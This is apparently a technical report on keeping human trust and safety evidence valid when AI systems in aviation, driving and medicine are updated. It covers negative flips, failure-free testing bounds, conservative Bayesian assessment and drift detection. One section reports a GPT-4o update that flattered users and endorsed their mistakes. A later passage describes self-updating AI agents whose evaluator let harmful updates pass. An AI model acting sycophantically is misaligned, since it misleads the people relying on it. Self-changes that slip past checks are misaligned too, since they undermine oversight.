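*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) reduces the requirements to three properties that a designer can work on. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status. Predictability means that each party can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them when planning. Directability means that each party can influence what the other does. A worker in the factory yard should be able to see that the delivery vehicle has detected her, foresee that it will stop at the crossing, and order it to wait. Johnson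 and colleagues want designers to provide enough of each property for the task and no more, since too much information can cause as much trouble as too little.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name only observability and directability as fundamental, but they count seeing what the automation will do next as part of observability. A display can show that an autopilot is about to level off, but it is much harder to show what a neural network will do with the next image.

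Klein and colleagues point out that making automation more adaptable may, ironically, also make it less predictable. They add that operators may be reluctant to adapt their own behaviour to a system that keeps adapting to theirs.

### Predicting without an explanation

A person can predict a system without an explanation of it. Suppose the camera-based altitude detector misses low approaches over snow and almost nowhere else. A pilot who has learned this can predict its failures without knowing anything about neural networks. Conversely, after every alert a heatmap might accurately show which patch of ground the detector responded to, but the pilot would still not know what the detector will do over the next field.

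EASA says that explanations for users should contribute to "anticipating AI behaviour", among other things. To test whether an explanation does this, researchers would have to show users new inputs and ask, before revealing each output, whether it will be correct. The share of correct predictions is a poor score, because if the system is right 95% of the time, a user who always predicts success will score 95% without foreseeing any failures. Researchers should instead report what share of the failures users predict, and how often they predict a failure that doesn't happen.

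### A tool or a member of the team

Aviation authorities disagree about whether a pilot should think of a learned system as a partner. The FAA says that AI cannot be a copilot and excludes it from crew resource management, the practices by which crew members coordinate and check one another. One reason is responsibility. Another is that pilots who think of software as a person may expect it to fail as a person would, whereas its modes and malfunctions are "notably different". A tired copilot usually slows down before making a serious mistake, but the altitude detector could work perfectly on 500 approaches and then miss the ground entirely over wet sand.

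EASA is developing guidance for "human-AI teaming", which its announcement of Issue 02 associates with systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. EASA distinguishes two kinds. In cooperation, the system helps the user achieve the user's own goal, and the two divide tasks according to a pattern the designers set beforehand. In collaboration, the user and the system share a goal and can reallocate tasks in real time, although the same task can never belong to both at once. This makes communication between them essential. During a descent, for example, the system might control speed while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone.

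The choice of approach affects how crews are trained. Under the FAA's approach, pilots learn the system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions, as they would for any other automation, and after an update they need to learn what has changed. EASA wants the applicant to identify each group of users, their responsibilities, the degree of teaming, and the training and skills the applicant assumes they have. Crews who collaborate with a system would also need to practise passing tasks back and forth and checking whether the crew or the system has each task.

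The FAA's approach leaves responsibility with the designer. EASA's scheme doesn't make software accountable either, but it lets tasks move between the pilot and the system during a flight, so investigators have to establish which of them was controlling the throttles at a given moment. A designer could blame the pilot for failing to do a task that the pilot thought the system was still doing.

The two authorities disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. What EASA calls "cooperation" has a fixed division of tasks and is much like an advanced autopilot, and EASA acknowledges that these systems don't really have "situation awareness", a term it uses for ease of reading. The authorities disagree mainly about "collaboration", where an update might change when the system offers to take over a task. EASA has nevertheless included teaming in its 2025 rulemaking proposal, which also covers simpler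 AI assistance, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

Calling software a teammate may not help people work with it. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared human-only teams with teams that believed one member was an AI, although a human expert secretly controlled it. The human-only teams did significantly better overall (p = 0.0001), though not on easy tasks (p = 0.44), and they benefited more from experience together. People evidently coordinate differently with a partner they believe to be a machine, even a skilled one. This gives some support to the FAA's caution, but the experiment didn't test whether people would have done better if the researchers had called the partner a tool.

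### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Users need to know when a system fails, even when everyone regards it as a tool. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens to that knowledge after an update. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developers then release a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she follows its wrong advice.

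Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model (the user's idea of when to trust the system) if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right. Developers who can't track every user's mental model can use a stricter condition, that the new version is right wherever the old one was. Few updates achieve this, so the researchers also define a score:

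compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't measure the number of negative flips, because repaired errors offset them. If a system's accuracy on 10,000 cases rises from 95% to 96%, the number of correct answers rises from 9,500 to 9,600. Each row below shows a different way to reach 9,600.

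| Old errors repaired | Negative flips | Correct answers | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 9,600 | 100% |
| 300 | 200 | 9,600 | 97.9% |
| 500 | 400 | 9,600 | 95.8% |

In the middle row, half of the new version's 400 errors are in cases where users had good reason to trust it, despite the score of 97.9%. Suppose users catch 60% of the errors they are used to but only 20% of new ones. With the old version, they missed 200 of the 500 errors. With the new version, they miss 80 of the 200 familiar errors and 160 of the 200 new ones, or 240 in total. Although the new version makes 100 fewer errors, the user and the system together let 40 more through. If users eventually catch 60% of the new errors as well, they will miss 160 in total, and the update will have been worthwhile.

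### A game with an updated assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Crowdworkers used an AI assistant named Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, to help them judge whether boxes were defective. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and break even. The researchers had assigned the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the boxes themselves, but they could learn which boxes Marvin got wrong.

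A worker who accepts every answer breaks even on average, because 80 gains of 4 cents equal 20 losses of 16 cents. If Marvin is wrong about all blue squares, and these are 20 of every 100 boxes, a worker who has noticed this will accept only the other 80 answers and earn $3.20.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers updated Marvin to 85% accuracy. For one group, the errors narrowed to part of the old pattern, such as only small blue squares. The worker in the example loses nothing from this update, and she can earn $3.40 once she learns the narrower pattern. For another group, the update introduced new kinds of error. If all 15 errors in 100 were now among boxes that aren't blue squares, a worker who kept to her old rule would gain $2.60 and lose $2.40, leaving 20 cents. Although Marvin would be more accurate, she would earn 94% less until she noticed the change.

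The results fit this reasoning. Workers with the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, and compatible updates improved performance. After the disruption, performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern.

Workers in the game saw the result after every box, so they could relearn quickly. A doctor has to wait a month to find out whether a patient returns to hospital, and may never find out if the patient goes elsewhere, so disruption could last far longer in practice. But the game probably exaggerates how much people rely on a learned rule, because the workers, unlike doctors, had no knowledge of their own with which to question a prediction. The experiment is good evidence that a better system can make a team perform worse, but it is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in a hospital.

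### Training a new version to keep old answers

Ordinary training gives a developer no control over negative flips, because the penalty that it minimises depends only on the new version's errors. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty:

new penalty = L + λD

L is the usual penalty for an answer. D equals L if the old version got that case right and zero if it didn't. With λ = 2, an error on a case the old version got right therefore counts three times as much as an error on any other case. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this encourages it to copy the old version's mistakes too.

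They first trained models without the extra penalty, using 200 examples for one version and 5,000 for the next, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Compatibility ranged from 40% for logistic regression to 76% for a neural network, both predicting deaths, so the type of model can matter as much as the task. Compatibility is probably higher for a mature product, whose developers rarely have 25 times as much data for the next version.

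With the penalty, developers could usually gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more. This is expected, because a new version can't keep every old answer while also learning a very different and better rule.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) bases the penalty for errors that an update introduces on each user's history, since a new error matters little to someone who never meets that kind of case. Choosing the best method for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely. Personalisation also conflicts with configuration control, since the manufacturer would have to test every user's version separately.

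Image classifiers have the same problem. Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon proposed focal distillation in 2021, in which the new network learns partly from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old one classified correctly. They also found that combining several networks reduced negative flips without lowering accuracy. Networks trained from different random starting points disagree on borderline images, and averaging their outputs removes much of this variation. But five networks need about five times as much computing as one, which may be too much for a small processor on an aircraft. Researchers later trained a single network to imitate such a group.

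Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple reported in 2024 that replacing the base model beneath a specialised language model produced negative flips, where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right, even when developers repeated the same specialised training. Their method, MUSCLE, trains a small additional component to preserve correct answers. It reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so at least 60% remained.

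Users can also notice a change that has little to do with ability. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's success at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither could do the task, so the skill hadn't got worse, but a product built around the March version's answers would have suddenly failed.

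### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their mistakes and encouraged doubtful plans, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI said in a post that May that its offline tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the measured results. It thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

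Counting negative flips on an ordinary test set would probably not have prevented this. A model can answer the same examination questions correctly and still change how it responds to someone who describes a bad business idea. Developers of conversational systems also have to decide which behaviors users rely on and test for those. The expert testers' impressions were the best evidence OpenAI had, but the company overruled them because they weren't quantified.

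OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated poorly. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes contained too little information, which left users to discover the change for themselves.

### Drivers whose cars change overnight

A surprise from driver assistance can be more dangerous, because the driver may have only seconds to react. Tesla switched on Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, by remote update in October 2015. Three months later another update limited its speed on residential roads and roads without a central divider. In October 2021 Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta within two days of release, because it caused false collision warnings and sometimes braked unexpectedly.

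There is little research on how drivers cope with systems that change. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of automated systems, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and published her observations in 2017. She had trouble forming an accurate mental model of the automation, and noted that software updates could make what a driver had learned out of date. Her account is detailed, but it covers only her own experience.

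Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems for a study published in 2023. Drivers said they had become complacent with the standard Autopilot. They found Full Self-Driving Beta, which Tesla updated often, stressful and described it as unfinished technology that needed constant supervision. People may watch a system more closely when they expect surprises, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updates, because the beta also drove on city streets, where more can go wrong.

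Neither study compared drivers just before and after a particular update with similar drivers who hadn't received it. Manufacturers could do this easily because they usually release updates in stages. They would need to count how often drivers in each group take over, brake hard or respond late during the first few weeks.

### Helping users keep up

Release notes are the easiest remedy, but they help only if somebody can describe the change. If most of the 200 negative flips concern patients over 80, the developer can advise doctors to check those predictions themselves, but the developer has no useful advice to give if the flips are scattered among all kinds of patient. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn the pattern of a system's errors more easily when it involves fewer features and has no random element, so a written warning is probably also easier to learn when it describes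 a pattern of that kind.

People may also forget a warning. In a 2013 experiment, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave drivers a correct, incomplete or wrong description of a cruise control system and had them use it in a simulator three times over six weeks. The drivers' understanding moved towards how the system really worked. However, they tended to forget problems they had read about but not encountered. Drivers most need warnings about rare failures, so a note on the day of the update is unlikely to be enough.

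Retraining users should work better if they can practise on cases where the new version fails. The recovery in Bansal and colleagues' game shows that people can relearn, at least when they get feedback every time. Airlines already train pilots on the differences between versions of an aircraft. This training is practical for one update a year, but if updates came monthly and each required two hours of training, an airline with 2,000 pilots would need 48,000 hours of pilot time a year.

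A compatibility limit puts the burden on the developer instead. An authority could, for example, allow no more than 50 negative flips in 10,000 cases, with a stricter limit where errors are most dangerous. It could add this limit to an approved update plan, which might otherwise check only the overall score. The evidence for the methods is encouraging but incomplete. In separate experiments, Bansal and colleagues showed that compatible updates helped people in a game with invented error patterns, and that their training penalty made real classifiers more compatible. They didn't test whether people work better with a classifier trained with that penalty.

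Delaying an update gives users time to prepare and lets others encounter unexpected behaviour first. After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would let some users try certain models before release. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users objected to losing a model they knew, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The objections show that people value familiarity, but not that they made better decisions with the older model.

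Delaying an update also leaves known errors in place. In the example of 300 repairs and 200 negative flips, a system that handles 10,000 cases a month makes 100 more errors for each month of delay. The delay is worthwhile only if more errors would get past unprepared users with the update than with the old version. That holds at the catch rates assumed earlier, where 240 errors would get past them with the update and 200 without it. If users caught at least 40% of the new errors from the first day, the developer should release the update at once.

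## How much test evidence survives a change

Even if users cope well with an update, the manufacturer still has to show that the new version is safe, and most of its evidence from service is about older versions. Evidence about rare failures, such as fatal crashes, takes years to collect, so it matters a lot how much of it the manufacturer may still use after retraining a component.

### The bound for failure-free testing

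Suppose a vehicle has fatal crashes at a constant rate of p per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough miles that a vehicle with rate p would pass only 1 − C of the time:

e^(−pn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/p

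At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p miles without a failure. The same formula applies to flight hours, so aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours requires about three billion hours without one, the figure already mentioned.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to claim a lower rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Certified Control* (2021) compares the 275 million miles with the 20 million that Waymo claimed at the time.

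A vehicle ten times safer than human drivers could also fail the test, because it still has a 26% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

The bound assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test miles represent the miles the vehicle will drive in service, and that the vehicle stays the same throughout. Independence between miles is also doubtful. A fault that appears only on one bridge will not show up in a thousand crossings of other bridges. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give assessors a way to include such doubts in the calculation and see how much they reduce confidence.

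### Why testing alone falls short

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours for complex software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion that year. The limit is reasonable because, for one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it allows about a 10% chance of a single such failure in 30 years.

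Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior distribution (how probable each possible failure rate seems before the test) and adjusts it in the light of the results. For an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, must be almost as confident before the test as after it that the system will run that long.

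Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. In data from one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Reliability rose less than fourfold while total testing rose nearly twelvefold, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

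Authorities have dealt with this in different ways. The aviation software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical failure rate for software, because no method of estimating one was trustworthy enough, and calls for good development practice instead. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check that figure with about 30,000 demands, and plant designers have to get the rest of the required safety from separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

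### Resetting the count

On the strict view, any update breaks the assumption of an unchanged system, so the count restarts at zero. IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini give a good reason for this. A faulty repair can make software worse by any amount, and they see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired software for a long time. Miles driven before Waymo's August 2025 release, which had a school-bus fault, would have misled an assessor of that release.

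Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider the strict view too harsh. They accept that the old miles no longer come from the same process as the new ones, but small changes rarely make a system radically less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. Under the strict view, a company that repairs a known fault also perversely ends up with less evidence of safety than one that leaves the fault in place.

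*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the assessor's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old version was 90% likely to be faultless and 10% likely to fail once in ten demands. If the assessor carries these beliefs over and the new version passes 100 tests, the chance that it is faulty falls to about three in a million. But if the developers reduced the possible fault to one failure in 1,000 demands, the new version is better than the old, yet 100 passes leave a 9% chance that it is faulty, because a fault that causes fewer failures is harder to find by testing.

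They also calculate what an assessor can claim from confidence in an improvement without testing the new version. Suppose the old version is known to fail once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor is 95% confident that the new one is no worse. In the other 5% of cases, the new version could fail on every demand, so the assessor can claim only that its expected failure rate is at most about 5%. Some testing of the new version is therefore essential.

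### Conservative Bayesian inference

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor has to state a complete prior distribution, and few people can justify one for a failure they have never observed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and takes the worst result consistent with them. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao have all worked on the method. An example from Salako and colleagues has these steps:

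1. **Choose the claim.** The new version should have fewer than one fatal crash in 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile), roughly the human rate, with 95% confidence.
2. **Work out the probability of the evidence.** If the old version's true rate is x and the new one's is y, the chance that they drive a and b miles without a fatal crash is (1 − x)ᵃ(1 − y)ᵇ.
3. **State the beliefs.** The assessor is 90% confident that each version meets its engineering goal of 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. No car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵, since tyres and engines can fail too.
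4. **Consider every prior distribution** that agrees with these beliefs.
5. **Use the least favourable one**, which leaves the lowest confidence in the claim once the evidence is in.

For the new version alone, the least favourable prior puts a 90% probability on a rate of exactly 10⁻¹⁰ and 10% on a rate just above 10⁻⁸. A much more dangerous car would soon have a fatal crash, so the hardest unsafe car to rule out is one only slightly over the limit. With this prior, the developer needs 75.5 million failure-free miles. The ordinary bound would require 300 million, and the entire difference comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence.

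When the assessor adds the old version, the least favourable prior consists of four cases.

| Probability at the start | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Meets the goal | Meets the goal |
| 5% | Just over the limit | Just over the limit |
| 5% | Almost perfect | Just over the limit |
| 5% | Fails constantly | Meets the goal |

The old version's first failure-free mile eliminates the last case. More old miles make it less likely that both versions are over the limit. But no number of old miles can rule out an almost perfect old version followed by a bad new one, so the developer has to drive the new version to do that. The confidence in the claim is then:

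0.85(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ᵃ⁺ᵇ / [0.85(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + 0.05(1 − 10⁻⁸)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + 0.05(1 − 10⁻¹⁵)ᵃ(1 − 10⁻⁸)ᵇ]

Setting this to 95% gives the number of new miles.

| Failure-free miles by the old version | Failure-free miles needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| Not used | 75.5 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 300 million | 19 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

In the last row, the developer has to drive the new version further because the old one has a much better record. This seemingly absurd result follows from the assessor's stated beliefs. A car that exactly meets its goal has less than an even chance of driving 7.55 billion miles without a fatal crash, whereas an almost perfect car is nearly certain to do so. The record therefore favours the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is bad. An assessor who finds that combination far-fetched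 has to add the reason to the stated beliefs.

The answer is also very sensitive to the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. At 95% confidence, a developer with 91 million miles from the old version needs another 46 million from the new one. At 99%, the developer would need none. Salako and colleagues want this confidence to be based on how often similar changes have made a system less reliable in the past. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a related problem, in which an observer who started with no opinion and has seen n successes in n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, an assessor would need to see 18 harmless updates in a row to reach 95% confidence, and 98 to reach 99%.

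However, checking whether any of those 18 updates raised the rate of fatal crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving on each one. A manufacturer would have to judge them by more common events, such as minor collisions, and assume that fatal crashes follow the same pattern.

The initial 90% confidence is just as hard to justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that it could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car. But 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver seems far too high if the car depends mainly on a neural network to see pedestrians and has not yet driven on a public road. The method is still useful because it forces the manufacturer to put that belief in writing, so a regulator can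 challenge it.

Test evidence can count for much less after a change in operating conditions, even if the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle driven through winter and then summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter total and 9% of the summer total, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Justifying 90% confidence would be harder for an update, because weather records can show that summer is easier but no comparable records exist for a retrained network.

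### What counts as a small change

Engineers who build bridges or engines gain trust by changing a proven design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this works only if engineers understand how each part affects the whole. They found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. In some large programs, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

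Similarity is even harder to measure for a neural network. How far the parameters have moved is a misleading measure of how much the network's behaviour has changed. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes many entries in the parameter table but none of the outputs. A tiny shift in the parameters can reverse the answer for any input that was close to the borderline. Retraining usually changes all the parameters, so engineers can't identify a set of inputs that the change doesn't affect.

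Engineers can instead compare the two versions' outputs. If the versions agree on 100,000 randomly chosen images, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than three in 100,000. At that rate, a car that makes ten such decisions a mile could still act on a changed answer about every 3,300 miles, and any of those answers might be a negative flip.

Developers may try to contain the change by retraining only one part of the system. This limits what they have to inspect, but it may not limit how the car's behaviour changes, as the school-bus fault showed. Zhao and colleagues consider a more promising possibility, that the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the network changes if a verified safety subsystem catches most of the network's mistakes. They call this only a first approximation, because an update also changes which mistakes the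 subsystem has to catch. For instance, if a new version overlooks pedestrians, a braking monitor that relies on its detections will miss them too.

### Tests that compare the two versions

Developers can get some evidence about a new version much faster than by counting its miles. In a regression test, they rerun cases that the old version passed. This takes few resources and catches the return of known faults, but the cases come from problems somebody has already thought of or met.

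Simulation lets developers repeat rare situations thousands of times. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, about 500 times its distance on the road, according to Zhao and colleagues. A simulated mile doesn't count as a road mile in the failure-free bound, because the simulated pedestrians and sensors may differ from real ones in ways that matter. In conservative Bayesian inference, simulated miles can instead strengthen the assessor's initial confidence that the version meets its goal.

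Developers can also run the new version beside the old one in service. Both receive the same camera and radar data, but only the old version controls the car. If they disagree on 60 of 100,000 decisions, reviewers need to examine only those 60 to find out which version was right more often. This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

This kind of trial gives a way to use the old record without judging how similar the versions are. Every failure of the new version is either one that the old version would have had too or one that the update introduced. Therefore:

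new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of failures the update introduces

The developer can take the first term from the old version's record and estimate the second from the trial, where the failure-free bound still applies. If reviewers find no potentially fatal new mistake in 30 million miles, the developer can claim that the update introduces fewer than one in 10 million miles. That limit is about nine times the human rate of fatal crashes, so the trial would be far too short to show whether the new version is safer than a human driver. It would still reveal more common faults before anyone was exposed to them.

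A recording also can't show the results of the new version's decisions. If the new version would have changed lanes where the old one did not, the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have responded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss this problem for safety monitors. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, so the answer depends partly on their model.

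Salako and Muhammad also show that records with too little detail can mislead an assessor. If a log records that a monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a real danger, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. They want each record to be complete enough for analysts to judge it later, including the driving conditions and the software version, which is needed to separate old evidence from new.

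Comparisons are less reliable when software judges them. When an AI agent proposes a change to itself, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a fresh side-by-side test against a fixed reference version, followed by a limited release. In a simulation, an automatic evaluator that overrated particular proposals let harmful updates through. Checking the evaluator separately for each proposal could prevent this, although the simulation was highly simplified.

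### Treating each update as a repair

Reliability engineers have long logged the failures of machines in use, found and repaired the causes, and checked whether failures become less frequent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose treating every update that an AI system makes to itself as such a repair. Each update would get a version number and independent tests, and engineers would compare failure rates before and after it. A person would have to approve any change with serious consequences. The proposal's main strength is that it doesn't assume an update is an improvement. Pan and colleagues have not tried it on a system that updates itself.

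They do analyse records of self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The failures were 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. For each company, the expected number in month t was:

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

A negative β means that disengagements per mile fell over time. They fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. The changes at Waymo (a 2% fall) and Zoox (a 1% rise) could have been due to chance.

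The same records cast doubt on the assumptions behind the failure-free bound. Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied twice as much as they would have if disengagements had been independent and their rate had changed only as the model describes. Pony AI's varied three times as much. Engineers who ignored this extra variation would overestimate the precision of their results. In Waymo's case, they might have mistaken the 2% fall for real progress.

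The analysis tracks the rate by date rather than software version, so it also doesn't show whether any particular update worked. Cruise's rate could have fallen because of better software, easier routes or less cautious test drivers. A disengagement is not a crash, and the count leaves out dangerous behaviour when nobody took over. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but argue against basing safety decisions on them.

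If the records included version numbers, the comparison that Pan and colleagues want would be practical for frequent failures. If one version has 20 disengagements and the next has 10 over the same distance, chance alone would produce a fall that large only about 5% of the time. At Waymo's rate in those years, one disengagement every 12,000 miles, a version would have to drive 240,000 miles to reach 20 disengagements, compared with 1.8 billion miles to reach 20 deaths at the rate for human drivers.

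### How much a fleet can show between updates

Waymo started installing its school-bus fix 77 days after it began releasing the faulty software. Suppose 3,067 cars, the number it recalled, all run the same version and each drive 100 miles a day. In 77 days they would cover about 24 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. How long the cars would need to drive depends heavily on how rare the failure is.

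| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free miles | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure per 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 1 day |
| Fewer than 1 per million miles | 3 million | 10 days |
| Fewer than 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 2.5 years |
| Fewer than 1 per 10 billion miles | 30 billion | 270 years |

A manufacturer can therefore apply the strict view to common failures, restarting the count with each release and getting an answer within two weeks. To get an answer for deaths, it would have to leave the software unchanged for two and a half years, even if it knew how to repair a fault. Adding up the miles of every version wouldn't be enough for Waymo either, because its total of more than 100 million miles was well short of 275 million.

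A company could accumulate the miles a new version needs by starting with a few cars and adding more as the evidence grows. Bishop and colleagues have worked out how to do this, in an approach they call confidence bootstrapping, which Salako and Muhammad describe. The formula from 1993 shows why this limits the risk. After a million failure-free miles, an assessor with no other knowledge can put the chance of another 50,000 without a failure at about 95%. If the company lets the fleet drive only that far before the next review, the public faces about a 5% chance of a failure. After 10 million failure-free miles, the company could allow 500,000 more at the same risk.

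Each stage is short compared with the record behind it, but the risks add up. Ten stages at 5% each would give a 40% chance of at least one failure. A company that releases a new version every few months would also repeatedly return to the early stages, where the uncertainty is greatest. Combining several updates into one release would let it spend more time with a version it has evidence for, but would leave known faults in service for longer.

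## Whether a departure from tested conditions can be detected

Test evidence for a model that nobody updates stays valid only while the model is used under the conditions its developers tested, so somebody has to notice when those conditions change. Existing detectors can detect a shift in the inputs as a whole, but are much worse at identifying a single unfamiliar input. They can't detect that familiar inputs now lead to different results unless the outcomes are known.

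### How conditions change around a fixed model

Write p(x) for how often each kind of input x occurs, and p(y|x) for how often the outcome y follows a given input.

Sometimes only the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used a model built on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients an Australian hospital would admit. The mix of patients' complaints changed greatly over the next six years. Such a change is harmless unless the model performs badly on the newly common complaints, as the altitude detector did on solar farms.

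A change in p(y|x) is harder to detect. Suppose doctors adopt a drug that halves deaths from pneumonia. Patients arrive with the same ages, temperatures and blood tests as before, but a model fitted to older records predicts twice their true risk of death.

Using a model can also change the data it receives. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* gives the example of a model whose inputs include the number of vital-sign checks. If an alert leads nurses to check a patient more often, the extra checks may raise the next score even though the patient is no sicker.

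*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes another kind, label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but the patients who have it look the same as before, as when influenza becomes more common each winter.

### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

The simplest test looks at one kind of input, such as age. Engineers sort the training values into bins, sort the recent values into the same bins, and calculate the population stability index:

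PSI = Σ (r − t) ln(r/t)

Here t is a bin's share of the training data and r is its share of the recent data. Suppose 20% of the training patients were over 65. The index is 0.05 if that share rises to 30%, 0.20 if it rises to 40%, and 0.30 if it rises to 45%. Williams and colleagues count 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate instability and anything above 0.25 as high.

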